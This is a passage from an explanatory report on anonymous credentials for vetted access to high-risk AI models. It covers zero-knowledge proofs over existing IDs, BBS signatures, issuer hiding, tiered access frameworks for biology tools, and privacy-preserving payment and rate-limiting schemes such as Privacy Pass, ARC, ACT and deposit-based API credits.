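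Crescent, another system for existing credentials, does much of its work once per credential. According to eid-privacy (2025), this preparation took 20 seconds and 593 megabytes for an SD-JWT on a workstation, and 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for a mobile driving licence. That seems tolerable for a tester with a powerful computer and one credential, but less so for someone with a cheap phone.

Reusing ordinary IDs adds complexity. Lehmann and Zacharakis warn that subtle mistakes in circuits have repeatedly caused serious vulnerabilities, and that adding a feature can mean redesigning the whole circuit. Lehmann helped develop BBS-based credentials and so has an interest in the comparison. Still, an error in the circuit could let an attacker prove something false, and the verifier would have no underlying document to check.

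| | Salted hashes | BBS | Proof over an ordinary ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can verifiers link two uses? | Yes, unless each use has its own credential | No | No |
| Can they do so with the issuer's help? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the holder prove "country not excluded"? | Only if the issuer signed that answer in advance | Yes, with an additional proof | Yes, with a suitable circuit |
| Approximate time and size of proof | No zero-knowledge proof needed | 10 ms and 1 KB, or about 350 ms and 1.5–172 KB with current phone chips | 500 ms and 300 KB |
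| Does the issuer need a new signature scheme? | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows concern only links made through the credential.

### The tester's policy, step by step

Suppose that the tester has a credential with an ordinary ECDSA signature and uses the third approach, with Piper's policy tests added to the circuit. The developer publishes its policy, the approved employers and the excluded countries. When the tester asks for the cyber model, the developer sends a fresh nonce. The tester's device signs the nonce, and the wallet proves that it holds a credential for which all of these statements are true:

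- An accepted issuer signed it.
- The role is "security tester".
- The employer is on the approved list.
- The country is not on the excluded list.
- The expiry date is later than today.
- The key named in the credential signed this nonce.

The developer receives the proof and the issuer's public key. It already has the other inputs to its check: the policy, the two lists, the date and the nonce. It doesn't receive the tester's name, employer, country or exact expiry date, or the signature and key that could link this visit to the next. The nonce prevents someone who intercepts the proof from reusing it. Nobody has published timings for this exact policy, but the proof would probably take about as long as Longfellow's, because the slowest step there is hashing the whole document, and a few more comparisons should add little time.

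If the tester's own firm issued the credential, the issuer's public key reveals the employer even when the employer attribute is hidden. To avoid this, the wallet could prove that the key belongs to one of several accepted issuers without showing which, a technique called issuer hiding. The blog Cryptography Engineering includes such a condition in its driving licence example, where the signature has to match one of fifty state keys. Frigo and shelat describe issuer hiding as a possible extension of their system, and Lehmann lists four papers from 2025 and 2026 that add it to BBS.

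The facts may also come from different issuers, such as a professional body that knows someone is a tester and a government that knows where they live. A single zero-knowledge proof can cover both credentials if it also proves that they belong to the same person, for example by showing that they contain the same hidden key. Otherwise, an unqualified person in an accepted country and a qualified tester in an excluded one could combine their credentials to meet the policy.

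### What a bare "yes" gives away

A perfect proof still reveals that the policy is met, and this can be informative if few people meet it. Suppose that 20,000 people hold a tester credential and only 12 satisfy the policy for a particular model. Before the proof, the developer knows only that the user is one of the 20,000. Afterwards it knows that the user is one of the 12. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates:

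> log₂(20,000 / 12) ≈ 10.7 bits

If only 12 of 20,000 credential holders satisfy a policy, the answer "yes" gives the developer about three quarters of the 14.3 bits needed to single out one holder. A failed attempt would reveal almost nothing, because 19,988 holders would fail. If 10,000 holders satisfied the policy, a "yes" would reveal one bit. These figures assume that every holder is equally likely to make the request, which is rarely true. If three of the 12 make most of the requests, the developer can make a better guess than the formula suggests.

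The 10.7 bits can reveal names only to someone with a list of the 12 people. In the weak reading, the developer has that list. In the strong reading, the issuer may have it, and the developer would need the issuer's help or another source, such as security firms' staff pages.

A developer can also identify a user by combining answers. Suppose a tester uses one pseudonym for two models, and 12 people qualify for the first and 300 for the second. If only one person qualifies for both, the developer has identified the tester without breaking any cryptography. The developer could not combine the answers this way if the two requests were unlinkable.

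A developer could narrow the group deliberately. If it sent one visitor a list of approved employers with only one firm on it, a successful proof would reveal where that visitor worked. Piper and colleagues note the same risk for very narrow numerical ranges and very small sets. The wallet could protect its owner by refusing any policy that the developer had not published for everyone. A concept for Germany's digital wallet from BMI, the interior ministry, contains a related safeguard. Organisations register the data fields they need for a type of transaction, and the wallet can refuse requests for more. That limits which fields an organisation can ask about, but a rule for zero-knowledge proofs would also have to limit how narrow each question may be.

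The simplest protection is a broad policy. A developer might use one tier for all vetted testers instead of ten specialised ones, so that each "yes" could come from more people. But a broader tier also gives the dangerous capability to more people, which the developer was trying to avoid.

### What European wallets can use

EU member states must offer their citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. EU law calls for wallets whose uses cannot be linked, yet the first version relies on salted hashes and ECDSA signatures, with batches of single-use credentials to reduce linking. According to Lehmann, this is because, for regulated uses such as national ID, the wallet may use only cryptography on an official EU list of "Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms", and the credential must be bound to a key in secure hardware, which on current phones means ECDSA. Zero-knowledge proofs are neither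 on the list nor supported by the hardware, according to slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, where Lehmann works.

Two designs are under consideration for a second version of the wallet. One combines a BBS signature from the issuer with an ECDSA signature from the phone, and the other puts ECDSA signatures from both inside a circuit. The European standards body ETSI is working on standards for both designs. *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (Levin and Zacharakis, 2026), a draft internet standard from July, describes how a phone can prove that it holds an ECDSA key without revealing the key. Lehmann thinks that phones can't avoid ECDSA in the short term but that issuers can, because their servers are easier to update.

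An AI developer may have more freedom than a government to adopt BBS before the official list includes it, since a professional body that certifies testers is not issuing a national ID. Testers also do much of their work on computers, and the TPM 2.0 standard for computer security chips already includes a way to bind anonymous credentials to hardware, though a particular laptop's chip may not support it.

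The number of requests may be a bigger problem for the developer. Lehmann and Zacharakis consider half a second and 300 kilobytes per proof acceptable for occasional online use but too much for frequent authentication. A tester's software might send 10,000 requests in a day. Making a new Longfellow proof for each would produce 3 gigabytes of proofs and take nearly an hour and a half of computation. Batches of single-use credentials would be smaller, but the issuer would have to sign 10,000 credentials a day for one tester. The tester could instead prove once that they meet the policy and receive a temporary pass for the session, but the developer could then link every request in that session. Another option is to exchange one proof for a supply of unlinkable single-use tokens, like those that Kagi's subscribers spend on searches.

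### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out an issuer's secret key from its public key, for both ECDSA and BBS, and then forge credentials that let an impostor pass as a tester. But it could not use the BBS proofs in the developer's old logs to discover who had made them, because the random number r in a BBS presentation hides the original signature completely, however much computing power an attacker has.

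eid-privacy's *Longfellow* page calls Google's system "post-quantum safe". This describes the proof system, which relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. The ID inside still has an ECDSA signature, so an attacker who could forge that signature could then produce a perfectly valid proof about a false ID. Issuers would have to switch to a quantum-safe signature, and the circuit would need new code to check it.

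BBS has no equally practical quantum-safe replacement yet. *SoK* (Chator, Green and Tiwari, 2025) surveyed blind, group and ring signatures, three related families that hide either the message from the signer or the signer from the verifier. It found that the quantum-safe versions were not yet efficient in both signature size and checking time. A developer could reasonably start with BBS if its credentials expire within a year or so, because the issuer could change the signature scheme at the next renewal.

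## Who could vouch for a user, and for what?

A credential can pass every cryptographic check and still be false. For example, an employer could certify a salesman as a security tester. The developer therefore has to decide whose signatures to accept, and for which facts.

### What an issuer can and can't check

Some attributes have an obvious source. A passport office knows a person's age and nationality, a payroll department knows who works for the firm, and a professional body knows who is on its register. But the developer of a cybersecurity model would most like to know whether a user who tests a system's security means well and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test.

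An issuer can certify facts that tend to go with good intent, such as a clean criminal record or ten years in the same job. Nobody can certify the intent itself, and someone with a clean record and a steady job can still misuse a model.

Permission is easier to vouch for, because the client who hired the tester knows whether it was given. The client could sign a short-lived credential stating that the holder may test certain servers until the end of the month. If the tester shows the list of servers, however, the developer learns who the client is and may be able to work out which firm has the contract. If the tester proves only that a client has authorised a test, the developer can't tell whether the test covers the server named in a prompt. A more elaborate proof could show that the server is on the list without revealing the rest of the list. The developer would still need some assurance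 that the client controlled the server, and public records of who controls which machine are incomplete.

### Four possible issuers

| Issuer | What it can attest | What it learns | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Legal identity, age, nationality, residence, some licences | Little that it doesn't already know | People without papers, and citizens of countries whose digital IDs the developer doesn't accept |
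| Employer or university | Job, role, training, approved project | That this person wants access to a risky capability | Freelancers, hobbyists, and staff of institutions the developer doesn't trust |
| Identity vendor | That an ID looks genuine and matches a face, age, absence from watchlists | ID images, often a face scan, and usually which developer wanted the check | People without an accepted document or unwilling to give a face scan |
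| Developer | Anything it has vetted, including its own view of the risk | Everything in the application | Anyone it turns down, and anyone unwilling to identify themselves to it |

Governments are the natural choice to vouch for a user's nationality. In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. If Americans had already held passport-based credentials, they could have proved their nationality without giving their names, and Anthropic might have kept serving them.

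The EU's digital wallet is one of the largest attempts at a government credential, but it is late. Only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the 24 December deadline. The wallet will at first hold only digital ID cards, according to *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), so it couldn't yet prove that someone is a security tester.

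The government wouldn't automatically learn that a citizen had used the card to reach a cyber model, but it could find out with the developer's help, because the wallet's first version relies on salted hashes. This would take a lot of storage and regular contact between the two. *Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) describes a less conspicuous method, in which a dishonest issuer produces credentials that look normal to their holders but let any verifier with a short tracing key de-anonymise them. The paper also proposes lightweight defences. With BBS, the issuer and the developer would have no signatures to match, but they could still compare times, which might identify a tester who collected a credential at 9:00 and used it at 9:01.

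Governments can also certify false information on purpose. A government could give its own hackers genuine credentials under invented names, and a developer that accepted credentials signed by any government would let them in.

Employers know a lot about a person's work, but they have a stake in whether that person gets access. A security firm that wants to use the cyber model will be inclined to describe its staff favorably. A professional body has less at stake in any one applicant, though it may know only that the person once passed an exam.

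Identity vendors such as Persona check documents well but are poor at verifying what job someone does. They also work for the developer. Anthropic can currently open the records that Persona holds for it, so the two wouldn't need to collude to identify a user. To act as an independent issuer, a vendor would have to put a credential in the user's own wallet, take no part in its later use and refuse the developer access to its files. A careless vendor might accept a forged passport or leak users' identity documents, as IDScan.net may have done.

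### The developer as its own issuer

An AI developer has the strongest reason to vet people carefully, because it suffers the consequences if one of them misuses its model. It can also certify judgements that no outside body would make, such as "approved for Daybreak Red". But it can meet only the weak reading of anonymous access, in which it knows who is approved but not which requests they make, because it has to check the tester's passport and job before it can sign a true statement about them.

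Some schemes seem to avoid this problem by letting an issuer sign an attribute without seeing it. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) calls this blind issuing. A tester could prove to OpenAI, in zero knowledge, that a professional body had certified them, and OpenAI could then sign its own credential without learning the tester's name. That would satisfy the strong reading, but only because the professional body had checked the tester and OpenAI had relied on that check.

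The weak reading also needs the right cryptography. If the developer both issues and verifies the credentials, batches of salted-hash credentials would give the tester no protection, because the developer would recognise every signature it had issued. The tester would need BBS or a similar scheme, and would need to know that the developer used the same public key for everyone, because a key unique to one tester would identify that tester.

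### The NTI framework for biology tools

The most detailed proposals for vetting users come from biology. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The paper sets out a scheme for AI tools trained on biological data, such as protein design models, rather than general chatbots. Carter and Butchello developed the scheme from interviews, six case studies and a workshop, and describe its checks as guidance that developers should adapt.

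The framework has four risk levels. Users face stricter conditions for downloading the whole model than for using it through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
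| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

Each condition adds to the one before. To be considered identifiable and legitimate, a user passes an automated check of an email address or phone number and shows an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the host checks identity more thoroughly, for example by video call or government ID, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. The host may also require a training module on preventing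 misuse. If access must be for a specific project, the host looks at grant documents, asks about the institution's oversight or contacts someone else there who knows the plans.

API users get easier terms because the host keeps control of the model and can monitor how people use it. Carter and Butchello suggest that even simply counting each user's queries could flag unusual activity, and that heavy users could face further checks. Anonymous access that prevented this monitoring would remove much of the reason for the easier terms.

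Small laboratories may not have the money to run these checks. An academic at the University of Virginia, writing in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), praised the framework but worried that universities would be slow to adopt it. Promotion committees reward openly released models, and hosting a managed service commits a laboratory to years of maintenance. A credential that many tools accepted would help with the cost, since each laboratory could rely on an issuer's vetting.

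### Institutions that answer for their researchers

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would give most of the vetting to research institutions. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so the host of a biological AI tool should put more weight on who is using it. The first of their three tiers works as follows:

1. A researcher applies for access through their own university, company or research institute.
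2. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, and vouches for the proposed use.
3. The host checks that the institution is on its list of trusted institutions and grants access.

The host decides which institutions to trust. It might ask whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives government research funding that comes with oversight, and has followed the rules before. The host might require little of this for a small protein model, but limit a model that designs whole genomes to institutions with a strong record of oversight. It would also refuse anyone who is on US sanctions or terrorism lists or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

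An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble could lose access for all its staff, which gives it a reason to check people properly. An identity vendor paid per check may have less reason to do so.

Feldman and colleagues compare the arrangement with the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government decides which agents to regulate and who may never handle them, and runs security checks on individuals. Each laboratory registers, appoints a responsible official and controls access from day to day. The comparison supports the division of labour but not anonymity, because the government checks scientists by name.

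The other two tiers screen the model's outputs and monitor each user's behaviour over time. Feldman and colleagues concede that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that a genuine employee could misuse a tool slowly and carefully.

### Which checks could survive anonymity?

Both proposals assume the host can trace a request to a person. Carter and Butchello put "identifiable" in the name of every restricted category, and Feldman and colleagues want misuse to be traceable to both the user and the institution. But most of the entry checks would work just as well if an issuer did them and the host never saw the user's name.

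A credential could include a researcher's affiliation, a thorough ID check and completed training as attributes. Someone would still have to match the researcher's name to their publications, but the university could do that. It could also sign a statement that it had approved a project needing a level 4 tool. Similarly, companies that make synthetic DNA often want signed approval from a customer's biosafety officer before they fill a high-risk order.

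Sanctions checks could move to the issuer too, but a credential issued in January wouldn't reflect a name added to a sanctions list in March. The issuer would have to keep credentials short-lived and check again at each renewal.

A credential could still let the host partly compare what users say they are doing with what they do. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who designs influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. This is unremarkable, but the same output from someone who claims to study mitochondrial genomes would call for a review. If the credential included the attribute "purpose = vaccine design", the host could make this comparison for a single request without knowing the user's name. The category would have to be broad, because "vaccine design for one rare virus" might identify a single laboratory.

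Following up on a flagged request is harder when the user is anonymous. In both schemes, a reviewer may want to ask the user about the request, and the host may want to know what else that user has asked. A pseudonym would allow both without revealing the user's name, but it would link the user's requests to one another. Holding the researcher personally responsible would require someone to uncover the researcher's name.

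One person Carter and Butchello interviewed for the NTI work said that some scientists might not want to give identifying information, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Interviewees also thought that some foreign scientists would have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. A credential from the scientist's own university that hides the scientist's name from the host would address the first worry and part of the second.

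### Who gets left out?

Anonymity doesn't help people who can't get a credential. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a human to assess applicants, because automated checks can't allow for unusual circumstances. Credentials make this possible, but the human would have to work for the issuer, and the proof the developer receives would contain none of the nuance of the assessment.

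Feldman and colleagues are less troubled by excluding independent researchers. They see little reason for someone outside cutting-edge biology, with no institution behind them, to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent. They add that most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an institution.

The laboratory argument doesn't apply to cybersecurity, where a freelancer with a laptop can find, confirm and report a flaw. Requiring an institution to vouch for each user there would shut out people who could make good use of the model.

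Under the Feldman proposal, an institution could sponsor an outsider by vetting them, overseeing their work and risking its own standing if anything went wrong. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That seems too harsh, because a university with thousands of staff to protect has little to gain from helping a stranger and may refuse a competent researcher because nobody there knows them.

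Whole countries can also lose out. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. It argues that restrictions like the June order encourage other countries to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't cover such models at all. An overly narrow list of trusted institutions could therefore reduce both security and fairness by pushing legitimate users, and some dangerous ones, to systems that nobody vets.

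The case for institutional accountability is strongest at the top tier, where one bad user could do enormous harm and few people need access. At lower tiers, a developer could accept more kinds of issuer, including professional bodies and regional research networks, and let people with no issuer to vouch for them apply to it directly. Direct applicants would still have access, but with only the weak form of anonymity.

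### Hiding the issuer

Even a credential that hides the holder's name normally shows who issued it. *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* (Sanders and Traoré, 2024) gives the example of someone who proves their age with a credential from a town hall and so reveals roughly where they live. The problem is worse for specialised research. Suppose a developer trusts 200 institutions, each with five approved researchers. Unless a proof hides the issuer, it narrows the possible holders from 1,000 people to five.

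Issuer hiding would restore the larger group. In one method, the wallet disguises the issuer's public key by multiplying it by a random number, adjusts the credential to match, and proves that the disguised key came from one of the keys on the list, without revealing which. In the simplest version, the proof grows with the length of the list.

Another method avoids this growth by having the developer sign the public key of each issuer it accepts. The wallet then proves two things about a key it keeps hidden:

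- The credential is valid under that key.
- The developer has signed that key.

The length of the list no longer matters, because the wallet proves that it holds one signature from the developer instead of going through all the alternatives. In an earlier design of this kind, a complete presentation took 688 bytes. Sanders and Traoré made theirs smaller by changing the credential's signature so that hiding the issuer adds only one element to it.

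*Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) brought the idea to BBS signatures. Its design, like that of Sanders and Traoré, requires the verifier to manage special secret keys for its list. *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys* (Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann, 2026) removed that requirement and kept the proof the same size even for thousands of issuers. As with lists of approved employers, the wallet should accept only a list that the developer has published for everyone.

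Hiding a credential's issuer makes it harder to hold that institution responsible. Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials* that earlier security models wrongly relied on issuers being honest. In their attacks, a user who conspires with one approved issuer can forge credentials with any attributes and pass as a customer of any trusted issuer, and nobody can identify the issuer that cheated. Their scheme prevents such forgeries. But no scheme can stop an approved university from signing a lie about its own staff, and if the proof hides which university signed, that university can deny it.

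One response is to require signatures from several authorities. Garg, Garg and colleagues (2025) designed issuer-hiding credentials that several authorities issue together, so a developer could require a minimum number of them to agree. One careless university could then not admit someone by itself, but the researcher would have to satisfy several bodies, which is hardest for people with few connections.

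Kaaniche and colleagues propose "accountable issuer hiding" instead. Each presentation includes the issuer's public key, encrypted so that only a designated authority can read it, and a proof that the encrypted key is the issuer's. The developer normally learns nothing about the issuer, but if it discovers serious misuse, it can ask the authority to identify the institution. The institution could then lose its place on the trusted list, as Feldman and colleagues want. The researcher's name would stay hidden, but if the institution had vouched for only five people, the developer would have five suspects. The institution might not know which of them was responsible and would have to investigate all five.

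## How can use be limited and paid for without tracking the user?

A reusable anonymous credential needs a cap on its use, because copies of it are hard to prevent and to detect. Suppose a trusted issuer has signed the penetration tester's credential, and the tester's wallet can prove that the tester meets the access policy without revealing anything else. The tester can repeat that proof as often as they like, and no one can link the proofs to each other. A thief who copies the credential can do the same, as can a thousand people who buy copies from the thief. A developer would notice an ordinary account being used from forty cities, but it can't tell whether anonymous proofs come from a thousand testers or from one stolen credential. A secure chip makes copying harder, but a thief needs to break only one weak chip among millions.

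The tester also has to pay. If the tester proves anonymously that they meet the access policy but then uses an API key billed to the firm's bank card, the developer can still see the firm's name, and the proof no longer keeps the firm anonymous. A quota counted per account has the same problem. The tester needs something closer to cash, which a customer can withdraw under their own name and spend without revealing it.

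### Chaum's blind signature

In the 1980s, David Chaum proposed having the issuer sign a serial number that it can't see. The usual comparison is with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the signature goes through to the slip inside, and only the holder opens the envelope.

The simplest version uses RSA signatures. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All arithmetic is modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The three numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e undoes raising it to the power d. With the toy values n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, buying and spending a token works like this:

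1. The tester's software picks a serial number, 9, and a random blinding factor, 2.
2. It computes 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 17 modulo 55, and sends 17 to the issuer.
3. The issuer takes payment, computes 17²⁷ modulo 55, and returns the result, 8.
4. The software divides 8 by the blinding factor and gets 4, which is the issuer's signature on 9.
5. Later, the tester spends the pair (9, 4). The verifier computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 9 modulo 55, so the signature is valid.

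Step 4 works because the issuer's secret power turns the blinding into a plain multiplication by r, which the tester can undo:

> (m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (modulo n)

The issuer saw 17 and 8, and the verifier sees 9 and 4. Even a company that is both issuer and verifier can't match the pairs, because every possible serial number has some blinding factor that would have produced 17. For example, a serial number of 37 with a blinding factor of 6 would also have produced it. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, notes that this protection doesn't depend on any limit to computing power. A quantum computer could forge new tokens but could not link old ones to their buyers.

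Real systems use a modulus of 2,048 bits or more, since anyone can factor 55 and work out d. They also hash the serial number before signing it. Otherwise someone could pick a signature, say 4, cube it modulo 55 to get 9, and present 9 as the serial number without having paid.

The verifier keeps a list of spent serial numbers and rejects repeats, so copying a token doesn't give the user extra requests. Since the issuer can't read what it signs, the key it uses has to determine what the token is good for. A developer might use one key only for tokens that each allow one request to the cyber model, and another for ordinary requests.

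### Privacy Pass

Kagi's single-use search tokens follow Privacy Pass, a protocol standardised by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, adopted Privacy Pass in 2017 so that people who had solved one puzzle to prove they were human would not have to solve more. The standard includes blind RSA signatures and a faster alternative called VOPRF, in which checking a token requires the issuer's secret key.

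As with other credentials, spending tokens moments after collecting them, or from the same IP address, can link the two events. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* recommends waiting before spending tokens and sending requests through an intermediary that hides the user's IP address and cannot read the requests. The intermediary no longer protects the user if it colludes with the developer.

Privacy also depends on how many people hold valid tokens. If forty testers have approval but only three hold valid tokens, every request to the cyber model comes from one of those three. Chainbound warns that any privacy feature sold as a separate plan has this problem, and says it would disappear if everyone had the feature by default. It also suggests making tokens expire at fixed intervals so that the developer can clear its list of spent ones. Shorter intervals keep that list small, but they leave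 fewer people holding valid tokens at any moment and reduce the time between collecting a token and spending it.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes other drawbacks. The issuer has to sign every token separately, so the work of issuing grows with the quota. It can't cancel a signed token without retiring the key for everyone, so a user who sends a request that is plainly part of an attack can still spend the rest of their tokens.

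Language model requests are harder to price than searches. A search costs about the same every time, but the cost of a model's answer depends on its length, which nobody knows in advance. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposed selling requests of a fixed maximum size. It used partially blind signatures, in which the issuer can read one part of the message but not the rest. The readable part contains the model type and maximum length, and the hidden part is the serial number. Thousands of customers can share the same readable part, so it doesn't identify any one of them.

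Mao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by asking one question ten times. The average response took 47.6 seconds with tokens and 45.0 without, an increase of 5.7%. Most of the increase probably comes from the test setup, since Cloudflare found that checking a blind RSA token takes 37 millionths of a second.

Two IETF drafts would add readable labels of this kind to Privacy Pass. In April 2026, a Google participant wrote on the IETF mailing list that Google already used the work in production (*Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts*, 2026). Slides for a May meeting show that both drafts still needed revision (IETF, 2026).

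### One credential, many uses

A tester who wants 10,000 requests could avoid collecting 10,000 tokens by getting one credential that works up to N times. The credential contains a secret key K, which the issuer signs without seeing. For use number i, the wallet computes a serial number with a keyed function F, which mixes K and i into a random-looking value:

> serial number = F(K, i)

The wallet sends the serial number with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the K inside a validly signed credential and that i is at least 0 and less than N. The proof hides both K and i. The N permitted values of i give N different serial numbers, so a user who tries to make an extra request has to repeat a serial number, and the verifier rejects the request. A thief who copies the credential shares the same N uses with its owner. For a daily quota, the wallet can feed the date into F along with i, which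 produces a new set of serial numbers each day.

Cryptographers call such a serial number a nullifier. It reveals reuse without identifying the user. K must also stay secret from the issuer, because anyone who knows it can compute all N nullifiers and find the matching requests in the developer's logs.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential of this type, called ARC. A user can present it for several requests at the same time. According to Cloudflare, one credential can also be used at several websites, with a separate quota at each. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025 on condition that cryptographers review it (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025).

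The group abandoned ARC nine months later, on 22 July 2026, because it had no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). Patton had explained the weakness in May. ARC computes the nullifier for use i by dividing a public curve point by K + i, and a quantum computer could recover K + i from the nullifier. Two requests that yielded, say, 812,004 and 812,019 would almost certainly come from the same credential, because real keys are spread over a range about 76 digits long. Anyone who stores the logs today could run this attack years from now.

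Patton also presented a repair that replaces the division with a random polynomial. Computing each nullifier then takes work proportional to N, which makes the repair unsuitable for large quotas.

### Anonymous credit tokens

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a different approach, ACT, which works like a prepaid card that the developer replaces after each purchase. In the paper's example, Alice buys 1,000 credits and makes a request that costs 50. She hands in her token and receives a new one worth 950, and the developer can't connect the new token to the old one.

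The token is a variant of the BBS signature, with the balance c as one of the signed attributes:

> A = (G + cH₁ + kH₂ + rH₃ + ctx·H₄) / (x + e)

Here x is the developer's secret number, k is the token's nullifier, r is a blinding number and ctx is a label, such as the name of the service. Alice's wallet picks k and r and sends only the point kH₂ + rH₃, so the developer signs the nullifier without learning it.

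To spend s credits, the wallet reveals k, s and ctx, and proves that it has a valid signature on k, ctx and a balance of at least s. Modular arithmetic has no negative numbers, so taking 60 credits from a balance of 50 would leave an enormous positive number instead of −10. To rule this out, the wallet writes the remaining balance in binary and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that there are no more digits than the system allows. The developer records k as spent and signs a token for the remainder, with a new nullifier that only the wallet knows.

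The developer can also return t of the s credits, which leaves a balance of:

> c − s + t

This solves the pricing problem. The tester's software could set aside 50 credits for a request, and if the answer used only 30, the developer would return 20 and the new token would hold 970 credits. The developer never sees the total balance, but it does see the amount set aside, the time and the IP address. A user who always set aside an unusual amount, such as 137 credits, would therefore be easy to recognise.

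Constantly replacing tokens makes ACT slower to use. The wallet can't send a second request until the new token arrives, unless it holds several tokens. If the connection fails after the developer has recorded the nullifier, the user has neither the old token nor the new one. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require the developer to keep the reply available for a while so the wallet can fetch it again.

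The table shows the resources the tester's 10,000 daily requests would use under each scheme, including those for issuing, scaled up from Cloudflare's measurements.

| Scheme | Data exchanged | Developer's computing time | Several requests at once? | Credit back for short answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with blind RSA | 8 MB | 27 seconds | Yes | No |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 1.6 MB | 1.6 seconds | Yes | No |
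| ARC | 2.9 MB | 7.4 seconds | Yes | No |
| ACT | 20 MB | 18 seconds | Only with several tokens | Yes |

All four require far less computation than a new Longfellow proof for each request. ARC requires much less computation to issue than single-use tokens but more to check, and at this quota VOPRF tokens require less overall than ARC.

Unlike ARC, ACT would keep past requests unlinkable even against an attacker with a quantum computer, according to Patton, although an attacker with one could forge credits. That should help ACT's chances, because the working group is now looking for alternatives with this property. But ACT is still a proposal by individuals. The February 2026 draft was set to expire on 17 August, as was a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), which fits ACT into Privacy Pass.

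### A deposit that the user can lose

All of these schemes reject a token that has already been spent, but a user loses nothing by trying to spend it again. *ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) proposed a system for language models and other paid services in which users who cheat lose their deposit. The deposit is held in a smart contract on Ethereum, the blockchain Vitalik Buterin co-founded.

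The user's software generates a secret key k and deposits a sum D. The contract adds a hash of k to a public list of depositors. The user's requests have ticket numbers i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the server sets a maximum price per request, C_max. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The user takes the next unused ticket number i.
2. The user's software proves in zero knowledge that the hash of k is on the list of depositors, that the server signed each refund the user is counting, and that the user can afford the request.
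3. It sends the prompt, the proof, a nullifier for the ticket, and two numbers, x and y, that act as the trap for cheats.
4. The server checks the proof, looks for the nullifier in its list of spent tickets, and runs the model.
5. The server signs a refund for the difference between C_max and the actual cost.

The test of whether the user can afford the request treats every ticket so far as if it had cost the maximum, and adds back the total refunds, R:

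> (i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

Suppose a user deposits $100 and each request is charged at a maximum price of $1. Without refunds, the money would run out after 100 requests. If each request actually costs 20 cents, the server refunds 80 cents each time, and the condition for ticket i becomes i + 1 ≤ 100 + 0.8i. This holds from i = 0 to i = 495, so the user gets 496 requests for $99.20. The user can't spend the remaining 80 cents, because they don't cover another request at the maximum price. The user can also send several requests at once if the deposit and the refunds already received cover them all.

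The trap relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. For each ticket, the software computes a slope a by hashing k together with i. It also hashes the prompt to get x, and then calculates:

> y = k + a · x

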